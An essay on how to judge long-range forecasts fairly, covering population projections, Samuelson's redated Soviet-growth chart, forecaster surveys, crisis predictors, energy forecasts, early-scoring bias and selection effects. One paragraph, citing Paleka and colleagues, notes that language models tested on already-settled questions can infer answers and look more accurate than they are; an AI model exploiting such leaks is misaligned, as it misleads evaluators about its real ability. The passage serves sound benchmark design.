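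Yakovenko takes the data as essentially confirming the growth pattern found in 1960, and they do confirm it for the three centuries up to 2000. But the slowdown after 2000 was already known when Yakovenko chose the new term, so the close fit up to 2023 is a hindcast. The test of the new formula is whether the population peaks and then falls steeply as predicted, and the predicted peak is already in doubt. DeGeurin gives a UN figure of around 8.3 billion for 2026, which is above the formula's maximum. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run slightly lower than the UN's, but whether the population keeps growing should settle the matter within a few years.

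### Official projections

Von Foerster's formula is a single forecast, remembered for its title and date. The UN has published world population projections since the 1950s and now revises them about every two years. Each edition replaces the last as the source of current figures, just as a refitted model replaces its earlier version. But the old editions remain available with their dates and assumptions, so researchers can score all of them, including the unremarkable ones.

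Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions 1975-2050*, gives the UN's medium projection for 2000 as 6.25 billion. The current estimate for that year is about 6.17 billion, so the projection was about 1 percent too high after roughly 25 years. The doomsday formula was 14 percent too high for the same year. Umpleby had good reason to say in 1987 that the population was ahead of schedule, but the demographers' lower projection for 2000 was clearly more accurate.

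In *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a US National Research Council panel reviewed the UN's past population projections. It found that projections of the world total had mostly been within a few percent. Errors for individual countries were much larger, averaging about 5 percent after five years and 17 percent after 30, ignoring direction. They tended to be larger for developing countries than for industrial ones.

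The demographer Nico Keilman examined official forecasts in industrial countries and found the largest errors among the youngest and oldest people. Forecasters had tended to expect too many births and too many deaths in old age. These errors can offset each other in the total population, so a forecast with an accurate total can still mislead a government that uses it to plan schools and pensions.

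### Why a world total looks better than its parts

Averaging explains some of this. If ten regions of equal size each have a typical error of 10 percent, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the total is 10/√10, or about 3 percent. If every region is off by 10 percent in the same direction, so is the total. This can happen when birth rates fall faster than expected in many countries at once.

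Errors that cancel out today may not keep doing so. Suppose two regions start with a billion people each. A forecaster expects both to grow by 1 percent a year, but one doesn't grow at all and the other grows by 2 percent a year.

| After | Error for the static region | Error for the growing region | Error for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | +22% | −18% | −2% |
| 60 years | +82% | −45% | −15% |

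At year 20 the forecast for the total looks excellent, although the forecasts for both parts are badly wrong. After that, the growing region makes up more and more of the total, so the error in its forecast matters more. Similarly, *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018) warns that groups with even slightly higher growth rates can come to dominate a whole population within a few generations and undermine any model of the total.

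Checking the parts of a projection is harder when the country groups have changed since it was made. The UN projection for 2000 that Keyfitz cites put 1.36 billion people in richer countries and 4.89 billion in poorer ones. The UN used to count the whole Soviet Union as richer, but it now places the former Soviet republics of Central Asia and the Caucasus, which had about 70 million people in 2000, among the poorer countries. Its current estimates for that year, about 1.2 billion and 5.0 billion, therefore can't be compared directly with the projection, though they make its errors appear to cancel. A fair score would have to use the groups as they were when the UN made the projection.

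Estimates of past populations also change. Moffett put the world population in 1994 at about 5.6 billion, and the UN now puts it at about 5.7 billion. That difference of nearly 2 percent is larger than the error in the UN's projection for 2000. Anyone who ranks good forecasts by differences of 1 or 2 percent should say which edition of the estimates they used.

A forecast total can also be right in its target year after being wrong for decades. *The Prospects for a Stationary World Population* (Frejka, 1973) described a middle projection in which the world population levels off at about 8.4 billion by 2100. The population is about 8.3 billion in 2026 and still rising, so it will probably pass that level more than 70 years early. If it then peaks and declines, it could be back at 8.4 billion in 2100, and someone who checked only that year would record a success.

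## Economic forecasts: moved dates, departing forecasters and famous correct calls

The UN's old population projections are easy to find and carry their original dates. Libraries also keep old editions of textbooks, but students read the newest one, so an author can move a forecast's date without many readers noticing. Paul Samuelson did this for about two decades in *Economics*, the most popular economics textbook of the postwar period.

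### Samuelson's chart of Soviet growth

Samuelson's fifth edition (1961) has a chart projecting American and Soviet output to 2000. American output starts at twice the Soviet level, and each country has a range of growth rates. In *The fragility of a discipline when a model has monopoly status*, Levy and Peart (2006) read two dates off the chart at which Soviet output would overtake American output. The earlier date is for the fastest Soviet growth and the slowest American growth, and the later one is for the fastest growth in both countries. They did the same for the 1967 and 1970 editions. The 1980 dates in the table come from Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010), a blog post that summarises Levy and Peart's later research.

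| Edition | Earlier date | Later date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1984 | 1997 | 23 to 36 |
| 1967 | 1977 | 1995 | 10 to 28 |
| 1970 | 1988 | 2005 | 18 to 35 |
| 1980 | 2002 | 2012 | 22 to 32 |

Marginal Revolution describes the date when the Soviet economy was forecast to overtake America's as "always pushed further into the future", which isn't quite right, because in 1967 it moved closer. Both dates assume the fastest Soviet growth on the chart, which also allowed for slower growth and a later overtaking. But the forecast failed whichever date is used, since the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with an economy far smaller than America's.

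Samuelson compared the forecast with events once. In the 1967 edition, which still had a chart starting in 1960, he wrote that the United States seemed to have grown at the very top of its range. The Soviet Union might have grown at the bottom of its range, which he put down to bad weather, poor crops and a shorter working week. Those growth rates should have delayed the date when the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, but his chart now showed earlier dates.

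In 1970 he gave the same excuses but started the chart in 1970, so readers could no longer see how the old projection had done. American output was again twice Soviet output, as Cafe Hayek's *Growing Fast and Getting Nowhere* (2006) points out. If one economy starts at twice the size of another and the other catches up at a steady rate after T years, the ratio between them after t years is:

ratio = 2^(1 − t/T)

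Counted from 1960, catching up in 1984 means a T of 24 and catching up in 1997 means a T of 37, so the ratio should have fallen to between 1.5 and 1.7 by 1970. Even the slowest Soviet growth on the 1961 chart was faster than the fastest American growth, so the ratio did not stay at 2 in any of Samuelson's projections. He might have had a legitimate reason to start again at 2, for example if economists had lowered their estimates of 1960 Soviet output, but readers couldn't tell from the new chart.

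Moving the start of the chart also delayed the date when the forecast could be checked. Someone who opened the 1980 edition in 1984, the earliest date on the original chart, would have found a forecast that nobody could check before 2002. According to Marginal Revolution, Samuelson never acknowledged the earlier failures in later editions, apart from remarks about bad weather.

The forecast probably disappeared from Samuelson's textbook in 1985. Notable and Quotable's *Saifedean Ammous on the failed forecasts of Paul Samuelson's economics textbook* (2024) traces it to the eleventh edition, in 1980, and 4liberty.eu's *Catch Up and Outpace!* says it was removed in 1985. Neither is a careful source (one misnumbers the 1961 edition and the other misdates Samuelson's Nobel Prize), but their dates for the forecast are consistent. Even after the chart was removed, Samuelson and his co-author William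 Nordhaus still wrote in 1989 that the Soviet Union proved that "a socialist command economy can function and even thrive".

Levy and Peart argue that economists of the time had only one model of a planned economy. It assumed that planners used resources about as efficiently as markets did, so a country that invested more of its output would grow faster. If the forecast failed, economic theory would look wrong, so textbook authors had a reason to excuse the failure. Levy and Peart published this as a prediction in 2006, before checking other textbooks systematically. To avoid "survival bias", they planned to draw their sample from the Library of Congress catalogue instead of its shelves, because people steal the best textbooks more often than the embarrassing ones.

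The fuller study, *Soviet growth and American textbooks* (Levy and Peart, 2011), found that American textbooks between 1960 and 1980 reported faster growth in the Soviet Union than in the United States but kept the ratio of Soviet to American output constant. Campbell McConnell's competing textbook put Soviet output at half the American level in 1963, with growth two to three times as fast, and still put it at half in 1990. Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?* quotes a passage describing "an asymmetric response to past forecast errors".

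Bryan Caplan, who writes the blog Bet On It, thinks left-wing sympathies explain more of the error than the choice of model does. Levy and Peart reply that Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner wrote textbooks further to the left than Samuelson's but did not make his mistake. Those textbooks described Soviet institutions in more detail and relied less on simple theory. The comparison covers only a few authors, so it can't clearly separate the two explanations.

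The chart is good evidence of how an author can redate a forecast, but weak evidence of how well economists in general forecast Soviet growth. It is well known partly because free-market economists enjoy telling the story. They are also the ones who remember G. Warren Nutter, an economist who argued from 1956 onwards that Soviet industry was much weaker than it looked. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER, 2020), which republished one of his books, calls him one of the few dissenters. Historians still disagree about how many specialists noticed the Soviet slowdown at the time, and counting famous failures and rediscovered successes can't settle the question.

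### Forecasters who join and leave surveys

Surveys of forecasters solve part of this problem, because the organisers record each answer when they receive it. The best-known one in the United States is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter. But forecasters join and leave the survey, and many skip rounds. Almost 450 people took part between the end of 1968 and early 2021, and on average each contributed to only 19 of the 210 rounds, which works out to about 41 forecasters per round. In 2020, 49 people submitted 151 of a possible 196 forecasts, so 23 percent were missing.

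Changes in who answers a survey affect its average forecast, the figure most people quote. Suppose 20 forecasters expect growth of 2 percent and 20 expect 3 percent, so the average is 2.5. If ten of those who expect 3 percent skip the next round, the average falls to 2.33, although nobody has changed their mind. In *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011) warn that the usual practice of tracking the average over time mixes changes in who responds with changes in what forecasters expect. They recommend following individual forecasters' predictions instead.

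Rankings can also mislead when forecasters take part in different periods, because some periods are harder to forecast than others. In an invented example, Anna misses growth by 0.5 points in a calm quarter and 2.5 points in a crisis quarter, while Ben misses by 0.4 and 2.0. If Anna takes part in 38 calm quarters and two crisis quarters, her average error is 0.6 points. If Ben takes part in 30 calm quarters and ten crisis quarters, his is 0.8, so he ranks below her even though he is more accurate in both kinds of quarter. A fair ranking has to compare forecasters over the same quarters or adjust for how hard each quarter was.

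Giving more weight to forecasters with good records might improve on the simple average. The standard way to choose the weights is a least-squares regression, which finds the combination of forecasts that would have come closest to past outcomes. With 40 forecasters, the regression needs more than 40 rounds in which all of them took part, but the typical participant has answered only 19. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, proposed handling these gaps by correcting the simple average for its past bias, or by estimating the missing forecasts statistically and then combining the completed set.

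It is less clear whether the people who leave had forecast worse than those who stay. A panel's membership matters because forecasters differ in skill. *All Forecasters Are Not the Same* (Rich and Tracy, 2021) found systematic differences in accuracy among participants in the European Central Bank's survey. The weaker ones may well give up first, but people also leave because they retire, change jobs or lose interest, and economists have paid little attention to the question. The answer is much clearer for investment funds, since those that disappeared had done considerably worse than the survivors.

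The size of any bias depends on how much the accuracy of the forecasters who left differed from that of those who stayed. If half of a panel leaves and the leavers' errors were 20 percent larger than the stayers', the stayers' average error is about 9 percent smaller than the original panel's. If the leavers were just as accurate, losing them makes the average less precise but doesn't bias it.

The Philadelphia survey also asks for forecasts of some variables over the next ten years. Nineteen quarterly rounds add up to less than five years, so many forecasters will have left before the ten years are up. Researchers can still include their forecasts, because the bank publishes individual answers under code numbers, but anyone who looks only at the current panel will miss them.

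### The economists who foresaw the financial crisis

Most people hear of a forecaster because of one striking success and never see a survey. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the economist Dirk Bezemer of the University of Groningen set out to refute the claim that nobody had predicted it. *"No One Saw This Coming"* (2009) lists twelve people who had, including Dean Baker, Wynne Godley, Steve Keen, Nouriel Roubini, Peter Schiff and Robert Shiller.

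Bezemer included only people who explained how they had reached their conclusion and connected a fall in property prices to a recession in the wider economy. The prediction had to be their own, be publicly available and give some indication of timing. These rules exclude vague pessimists and people who only claimed afterwards that they had known. Several people published reasoned warnings before the crisis, which is enough to show that it was foreseeable in principle.

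But Bezemer applied his rules only to people who had been right, so his list can't be used to calculate how often people who met those rules were wrong. With enough commentators, a few will have predicted any given crash by luck, just as some unsound models match events. Requiring a detailed argument reduces their number, but wrong predictions can come with detailed arguments too.

The missing failures matter more for Bezemer's other conclusion. He found that the people on his list tended to track debt and flows of credit, often with models built on accounting relationships, while the models that most official forecasters used left these out. That difference could plausibly explain their success. A test would have to start from everyone who used such models before 2007 and count how many gave no warning, then do the same for economists who used other models. It would also have to count how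 often each group had predicted crises that never came.

A forecaster famous for one correct call may have been wrong about other things. Schiff correctly expected American house prices to collapse, but he also expected the dollar to fall and foreign shares to hold up better than American ones. In 2008 the dollar rose, and foreign shares fell further than American ones. An investor who trusted his other forecasts because he was right about housing could have lost a great deal of money.

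Most of the predictions on Bezemer's list were made in the few years before the crisis, so they are not long-range forecasts. But the same selection would affect a list of people who correctly predicted something 30 years ahead.

### Why a correct extreme forecast can be a bad sign

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can indicate poor judgment. They used the *Wall Street Journal*'s surveys of economists from July 2002 to July 2005, and counted a result as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average forecast. Economists who correctly predicted more of the extreme results were less accurate overall, and the one who correctly predicted the most had by far the worst record. The results of two laboratory experiments fitted the same pattern.

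The explanation depends on how people use uncertain information. Suppose that growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and that a forecaster's private estimate of it has a random error of the same size. When the estimate is 3 points above average, part of that is probably error. The best forecast multiplies the estimate by:

variance of growth ÷ (variance of growth + variance of the error)

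Here that is 1/2, so a careful forecaster predicts 1.5 points above average. An overconfident one uses the estimate unadjusted and predicts 3. If growth is in fact 3 points above average, the overconfident forecaster has a 38 percent chance of being within half a point, while the careful one has a 2 percent chance. The table also includes a careful forecaster with better information, whose private estimate has a typical error of half a point.

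| Forecaster | Chance of being close when growth is 3 points above average | Chance of being close in general |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, ordinary information | 2% | 52% |
| Overconfident, ordinary information | 38% | 38% |
| Careful, better information | 40% | 74% |

If the first two types are equally common and there are no other forecasters, 94 percent of those who called the boom are overconfident. The boom has made this less accurate group famous. Denrell and Fang's result does not always hold, because the third type, a forecaster with much better information, also gets extreme events right about as often as the overconfident one. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing from one correct extreme call about which of these two made it, but can tell them apart by their forecasts for ordinary years, when the better-informed forecaster is close about twice as often.

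The survey covers only three years of short-range forecasts, and its results could have been different in a period with more large shocks. But the reasoning applies at any horizon if forecasters have poor information, as they usually do about events decades away. Their false alarms are also harder to find decades later.

### Forecasts of American energy use in 2000

*What Can History Teach Us?* (2002), by Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey, reviews long-term forecasts of American energy use without starting from the successful ones. It covers forecasts that looked at least two decades ahead, with 2000 as the main target year. One comparison uses a Department of Energy report that summarised dozens of forecasts from the 1970s. The report's compilers did not know what would happen, so they could not have favoured the forecasts that turned out well.

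Actual energy use in 2000 was at the very low end of the range, at about 99 quads (quadrillion British thermal units), up nearly half from about 68 in 1970. Energy use had roughly doubled between 1950 and 1970, and if that growth rate had continued, it would have reached about 186 quads in 2000, which is 88 percent too high. A forecast of no change from 1970 would have been 31 percent too low. So a 1970 forecast of anything above about 130 quads was less accurate than a forecast of no growth for 30 years.

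Craig and his co-authors thought the main reason was that forecasters had not foreseen how the economy would respond to the oil embargoes of the 1970s. Higher prices and new policies made cars, buildings and factories more efficient, and by 2000 the economy was more than two and a half times its 1970 size. Many forecasters had assumed energy use would grow roughly in step with output. Because they shared this assumption, they mostly erred in the same direction, and the spread between their forecasts made the future look less uncertain than it was.

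Some of these forecasts may have failed because people took them seriously. Craig and his co-authors consider a forecast most successful when it changes what people do by showing them the consequences of doing nothing. That is a fair way to judge a forecast's usefulness, but not its accuracy.

The forecast that people remember from this period is one of the accurate ones. In a 1976 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, *Energy Strategy: The Road Not Taken?*, the physicist Amory Lovins described a "soft path" on which energy use would be about 95 quads in 2000, far below most official forecasts. His total was within about 4 percent of actual use. He was right about efficiency, but on his soft path roughly a third of that energy came from solar, wind and other small-scale renewable sources, and in 2000 all renewable energy, including large dams, supplied about 6 percent. Someone who knew only his total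 would conclude that people in the 1970s forecast energy use very well, but the larger set of forecasts shows that most of them did not.

### Testing growth forecasts over 10, 25 and 50 years

Few people have published 50-year growth forecasts with stated probabilities, and fewer did so long enough ago for anyone to score the forecasts. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, instead tested six statistical methods on historical data. The data cover ten variables, including growth in GDP per person, inflation and interest rates, each for 7 to 18 countries. Most of the 136 series run from the 1870s to 2020.

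For GDP per person, Lunsford and West first gave each method only the data from 1871 to 1918. The method then produced a range for average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They moved forward one year at a time until the data ran out, which gave 93 ten-year forecasts per country, 78 for 25 years and 53 for 50 years. The ranges were meant to contain the outcome 68 percent of the time. The coverage rate is the share of ranges that did, so a well-calibrated method has a coverage rate close to 68 percent.

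The table shows the median coverage rates of four of the methods, with the range of the middle half of results in brackets for the two best. Each rate combines results for six variables that tend to return to a stable average, which are growth in GDP per person, productivity growth, inflation, money growth, population growth and share returns.

| Assumption about growth | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
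|---|---|---|---|
| Each year is independent | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Part of each year's deviation carries over to the next | 70% (61–80) | 66% (53–78) | 54% (28–80) |
| The data determine how long deviations last | 73% (66–80) | 67% (55–77) | 58% (32–81) |
| Deviations never fade | 95% | 98% | 100% |

Lunsford and West judged the two middle methods reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but found no method well calibrated at 50. Median coverage was 58 percent, but a quarter of the series had coverage below 32 percent.

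The first method fails because its ranges get narrower as the horizon gets longer. If years are independent, good and bad ones tend to cancel out, and the typical error in a forecast of average growth over h years is:

σ × √(1/h + 1/n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth and n is the number of past years used. If σ is 4 points and n is 48, the typical error should be 1.4 points for a ten-year average and 0.8 points for a 50-year average. But wars, recoveries and periods of rapid catching up can change growth for decades, so their effects take longer to cancel out. The last method instead gives ranges that are too wide. At 50 years they are typically 24 times as wide as those of the first method, so they contain nearly every outcome and are of little use to anyone planning a pension system.

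These coverage rates also rest on less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because the forecasts overlap. A forecast for 1919–1968 and one for 1920–1969 share 49 years. Lunsford and West count at most ten non-overlapping forecasts per country at ten years, four at 25 years and two at 50. The countries are not independent either, since most went through the same world wars and depression.

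The study tests methods on past data, not forecasts that people published. No forecasts can go missing, because a computer can produce them all. But the task is also easier in some ways than it was for real forecasters. Nobody in 1918 had GDP figures, which researchers reconstructed much later, and Lunsford and West used the latest versions of all their data. They also chose the methods in 2024, and economists had designed three of the six as recently as 2016, with a century of results already available.

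The list of countries still has some selection bias. A country needs economic records going back about 150 years to be included, and most countries with such records are rich today. Argentina, which was one of the world's richer countries in 1900 and then fell far behind, is not on the list.

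## Forecasts scored before they are due

Lunsford and West scored each forecast only after its full 10, 25 or 50 years had passed. People who judge published forecasts often score them sooner. When a forecast gives the chance that something will happen by a certain year, the event can happen early, but in most cases it can't be ruled out until the due date. A scorer who counts the events that have happened and leaves out those still pending will therefore find many that happened and hardly any that didn't, so even perfect probabilities will look too low.

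Suppose a forecaster makes 100 forecasts, each giving a different event a 20 percent chance of happening within 20 years. The probabilities are exactly right, and each event is equally likely to come in any of those years. After five years, about five events have happened and the other 95 forecasts are pending. The only settled forecasts are those whose events happened, so the rate among them is 100 percent. It is still 100 percent after 19 years, when about 19 events have happened. A year later the remaining forecasts come due, and the rate drops to about 20 percent.

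Counting pending events as failures is not a fair way to score forecasts early. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 20 percent chance of happening within 20 years, and 5 of them happen in the first five years. Counting the other 95 as failures gives a rate of 5 percent, so the forecaster seems to have overstated the risk by a factor of four. That rate should be compared with each event's chance of happening in the first five years, which is 5 percent in this example, but the forecaster stated only the 20-year figure.

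Real collections usually mix pending forecasts with ones that have come due, which makes the error smaller and harder to notice. If the scorer adds 100 equally good 20 percent forecasts whose due dates have passed, 25 of the 105 settled forecasts, or 24 percent, have come true.

The bias reverses for events that people can rule out early but not confirm early. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so in 2025 the only possible settled answer was no. Even perfect probabilities for questions like this look too high when scored early.

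### How large the error is

The economist Niklas Lehmann named and measured this problem in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025). Lehmann first simulated 100,000 independent events, each with its own bell-shaped distribution of possible dates and a randomly chosen due date. A perfect forecaster knew these distributions and stated the exact probability that each event would happen by its due date. Lehmann then checked the forecaster's calibration at ten equally spaced times. At the first nine, events happened more often than the forecaster had said. The stated probabilities matched the frequencies only at the last check, when every due date had passed.

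He then looked at Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy. By August 2024 it had 435,259 probability forecasts on 2,018 settled yes-or-no questions. Of these questions, 35 were not yet due. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including these 35 raised the frequency of events, for a given forecast probability, by 1.47 percentage points.

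All 35 events had happened, so the direction of that change was certain. Its size is also about what we would expect. If 30 percent of the other 1,983 events happened, adding 35 that all did raises the rate by 1.2 percentage points. Metaculus already corrects for the bias in its public track record.

An error of 1.47 points is small, but under 2 percent of the questions caused it, and in a collection of long-range forecasts most questions may still be pending. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers 41 questions about when various developments in artificial intelligence would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected. Five resolved before the date by which forecasters had given only a 25 percent chance of resolution.

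Five of the 41 questions settled before their 25 percent dates, the dates by which forecasters had given them a 25 percent chance of settling. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the forecasters expected progress to be too slow, because questions with early answers are the most likely to have settled so far. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about ten of the 41 would eventually settle before their 25 percent dates, so five is not surprising. The post tries to correct for the selection by including the unsettled questions and estimating how many of the 41 should have settled by the time it was written. Forecasters had given four of the 41 a chance of between 25 and 50 percent of settling by that time, and one of the four did.

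### The due-date rule

Lehmann's main remedy is to score only forecasts whose due dates have passed. This discards some forecasts that events have already settled, such as the one about Kabul. Including them would bias the score, because selecting forecasts by the date they settled favours one result. Selecting by due date avoids this bias because the forecaster chose that date before anyone knew the outcome.

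Long-range forecasts can take decades to come due. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in different parts of California over the next 30 years. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the survey had put the 30-year chance of one above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10 percent. The survey made forecasts for many other areas, and those where nothing has happened yet still have until 2038. Counting only the earthquakes that have already happened makes it seem that the survey underestimated the danger. Under a strict due-date rule, no one can score its forecasts before 2038.

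Lehmann's other remedy, which he prefers, is to ask forecasters for a probability for each year. A scorer can then add up the years that have passed and compare the total with events so far. If the forecaster gave only one figure, the scorer can spread it over the period by assuming that the yearly risk is constant:

chance by year s = 1 − (1 − p)^(s/h)

Here p is the stated chance over all h years. A 10 percent chance over 30 years becomes about 6 percent over the first 18, from 2008 to 2026. The assumption is reasonable for many natural hazards but less so for a new technology, which may be almost impossible for a decade and then quite likely. In that case, the score depends heavily on the scorer's guess about timing.

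Paleka and colleagues recommend a version of the due-date rule for testing language models, in which researchers use only questions for which they could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of scoring. To avoid waiting, researchers often test models on past questions that already have answers. A model that knows that a question about a civil war in Sudan before 2036 has already settled can infer that the answer is yes. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published test set and 10 percent in another had this flaw. Early settlement makes an honest forecaster look badly calibrated, but it can make a model that exploits it look more accurate than it is.

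### How this differs from survival analysis

Statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem in survival analysis, the study of how long it takes for something to happen, such as a death or a machine failure. When a study of lifespans ends, some people are still alive. Their lifespans are censored, meaning that researchers know only their minimum length. Leaving these people out would make lives look too short, so researchers use methods that count the years each person is known to have lived.

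Lehmann thinks the similarity ends there, for two reasons. Survival analysis usually studies a population, such as patients or machine parts, while a set of forecasts may cover an earthquake, a war and the legal status of the gray wolf. Censoring in survival analysis also has several causes, including missed follow-up appointments, whereas a forecast is censored only because its outcome isn't known yet.

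The first difference matters more in practice. Researchers can use data on patients who have died to estimate the risk for those still alive, but they can't use a war to estimate the risk of an earthquake. Forecasts that give yearly probabilities avoid this problem because each one implies an expected number of events to date. Insurers similarly compare the number of deaths among their customers with the number expected from a life table.

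### Forecasters who lean towards early events

The due-date rule works because the bias arises only when someone assembles the record. But early settlement may also change the forecasts themselves. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) note in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that forecasters usually get their reward, in money or reputation, as soon as the outcome is known. If an event could happen at any time before the due date, a forecaster who gave it a high probability could be rewarded next month, while one who gave it a low probability may have to wait until the due date. Anyone who prefers earlier rewards therefore has a reason to exaggerate the probability.

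The size of the exaggeration depends on how much the forecaster discounts later rewards. Under a standard scoring rule, which would otherwise make honesty the best policy, the most rewarding forecast is:

best report = p × w₁ ÷ (p × w₁ + (1 − p) × w₀)

Here p is the probability the forecaster actually believes, w₁ is the average present value of a reward received when the event happens, and w₀ is the present value of a reward received on the due date if it doesn't. For one of the 20-year forecasts in the earlier example, if the forecaster values a reward 5 percent less for each year of waiting, w₁ is about 0.63 and w₀ is about 0.36. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20 percent then does best by reporting about 30 percent.

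Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect on Metaculus, which awards points soon after a question settles. They sorted the questions by hand and compared 775 about events with a fixed date, such as elections, with 798 about events that could happen before the deadline but could not be ruled out until then. They left out questions that were not yet due, since these would have introduced the bias that Lehmann had described. They also compared each of 202 active forecasters' forecasts on the two kinds of question, in case the two kinds had attracted different people, and weighted the questions so that both groups covered similar topics.

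Forecasts were higher for the events without a fixed date. When events happened 30 percent of the time, the average forecast was 32.9 percent for those with a fixed date and 36.4 percent for those without. When events happened 70 percent of the time, the averages were about 70 and 79 percent. These figures come from straight lines fitted to the data, which fail at the top end because they imply an average forecast of 100.4 percent for events without a fixed date that happen 90 percent of the time.

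The difference is convincing, but impatience may not be the only cause. Half of the forecasts covered less than four months. Over that time, a discount of 5 percent a year would justify raising a 30 percent forecast by less than half a percentage point. Either people are far more impatient for points than for money, or something else contributes, such as a general tendency to expect too much change.

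Hoga and Lehmann argue against such a tendency because forecasts were too low on a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen. But people who expect too much change would also give forecasts that are too low on those questions. If impatience is the cause, the effect should be larger for long-range forecasts. Hoga and Lehmann could not test this because most long-range questions on Metaculus had not settled.

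The two effects can partly offset each other, because scoring too early makes probabilities look too low and impatience makes them too high. A set of exaggerated forecasts may therefore seem well calibrated until the remaining forecasts come due. Hoga and Lehmann think the best remedy for impatience is usually to hold back all rewards until a fixed date. But commentators can still gain a reputation as soon as a prediction comes true, and few forecasters will care much about a reward that is 30 years away.

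### Forecasts that prevent their own test

Some forecasts never come due because people act on them. If a company expects a new product to sell badly, it may cancel the launch, and nobody finds out how well the product would have sold. In *The Forecaster's Dilemma*, Ehrman and Shugan (1995) call such forecasts "influential" and describe two opposing effects.

One selection bias is called the Survivor's Curse. Suppose that 100 products would each sell 100 units if launched. A forecaster predicts 80 for half of them and 120 for the other half, so the forecasts are right on average. The company launches only the products forecast to sell at least 100. All 50 launched products had forecasts of 120 but sell 100, so the forecaster looks too optimistic. The 50 forecasts that were too low remain untested because those products are not launched.

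The second effect, Prophet's Fear, is a response to this. A company notices the loss when a product fails after an optimistic forecast, but not what it loses by never launching a good product, so forecasters have a reason to be pessimistic. If the forecaster in the example subtracts 20 from every forecast, the forecasts become 60 and 100. The company launches the same 50 products, which sell exactly as predicted, so the tested forecasts look perfect even though the full set is 20 units too low on average.

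The Survivor's Curse matters in a long dispute about why roads and railways tend to cost more and bring fewer benefits than planners predicted. The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg has argued that honest errors would not lean so consistently in one direction. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that honest errors can. They took 461 projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021, treated the official costs and benefits as true, and added random errors that averaged zero. They then selected the 100 projects that seemed to offer the most benefit for their cost.

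When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, the selected projects cost about 15 percent more than predicted, and their predicted benefits were about 15 percent too high. With a standard deviation of 50 percent, both figures rose to about 30 percent. Average cost overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from zero to 50 percent, so selection alone could produce errors of the size researchers have found. Eliasson and Fosgerau claim only that overruns can't prove planners are dishonest, not that planners are always honest.

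Requiring a higher ratio of benefits to costs for approval would make the forecasts look even more optimistic, because projects would need more favorable forecasting errors to pass. The forecasts were still useful, because the selected projects turned out much better on average than randomly chosen ones would have.

### Scoring only the extreme occasions

People often judge forecasts only after a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though the scientists were later acquitted. Economists who become famous for predicting a crisis benefit from the same habit. If people check forecasts only when something extreme has happened, a forecaster's best strategy is to always predict something extreme. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues,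 2015) addresses this problem, which differs from the one in Ehrman and Shugan's almost identically titled paper.

They simulated 10,000 outcomes that varied around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A third of the variance was predictable and the rest was chance. An informed forecaster knew the predictable part, a second forecaster always said zero, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to every forecast the informed forecaster made. The table shows each forecaster's average error.

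| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5 percent of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist has by far the worst record overall but the best one for the highest outcomes, like the overconfident forecasters who correctly predict a boom. When the outcome is 2, informed forecasts average 0.67 and the extremist's average 3.17, which is slightly closer to 2. Scoring only extreme outcomes therefore makes good forecasts look too cautious, though this problem disappears when outcomes are highly predictable.

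The same reversal occurred with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models that forecast American economic growth and inflation up to a year ahead, using data from 1985 to 2011. A model that allowed the economy's behaviour to change over time predicted growth best across all quarters. When they scored only the weakest tenth or so of quarters for growth, a simpler model scored best. For the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed, implausibly, to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter.

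Their remedy is to score every occasion. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) also points out that sorting the occasions by outcome can mislead even if the scorer discards none. In the simulation, the informed forecasts are too low on average for high outcomes and too high for low ones, even though they make the best possible use of the available information. Sorting by forecast avoids this problem, so to find out how well someone predicts disasters, a scorer should take all the occasions on which that person predicted one, including those when nothing happened.

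## Complete counts of published climate forecasts

Scoring every forecast requires a complete list, including forgotten forecasts. Such lists are rare for forecasts made decades ahead, but researchers have compiled a few for climate forecasts from the 1960s onwards.

### Global cooling and other remembered failures

A few scientists in the 1970s predicted global cooling, and people who distrust climate forecasts often cite those predictions. The world seemed to have cooled slightly since the 1940s, and pollution particles reflect sunlight, so it was reasonable to consider that cooling might continue. *Newsweek* and other magazines brought the idea to a wide audience.

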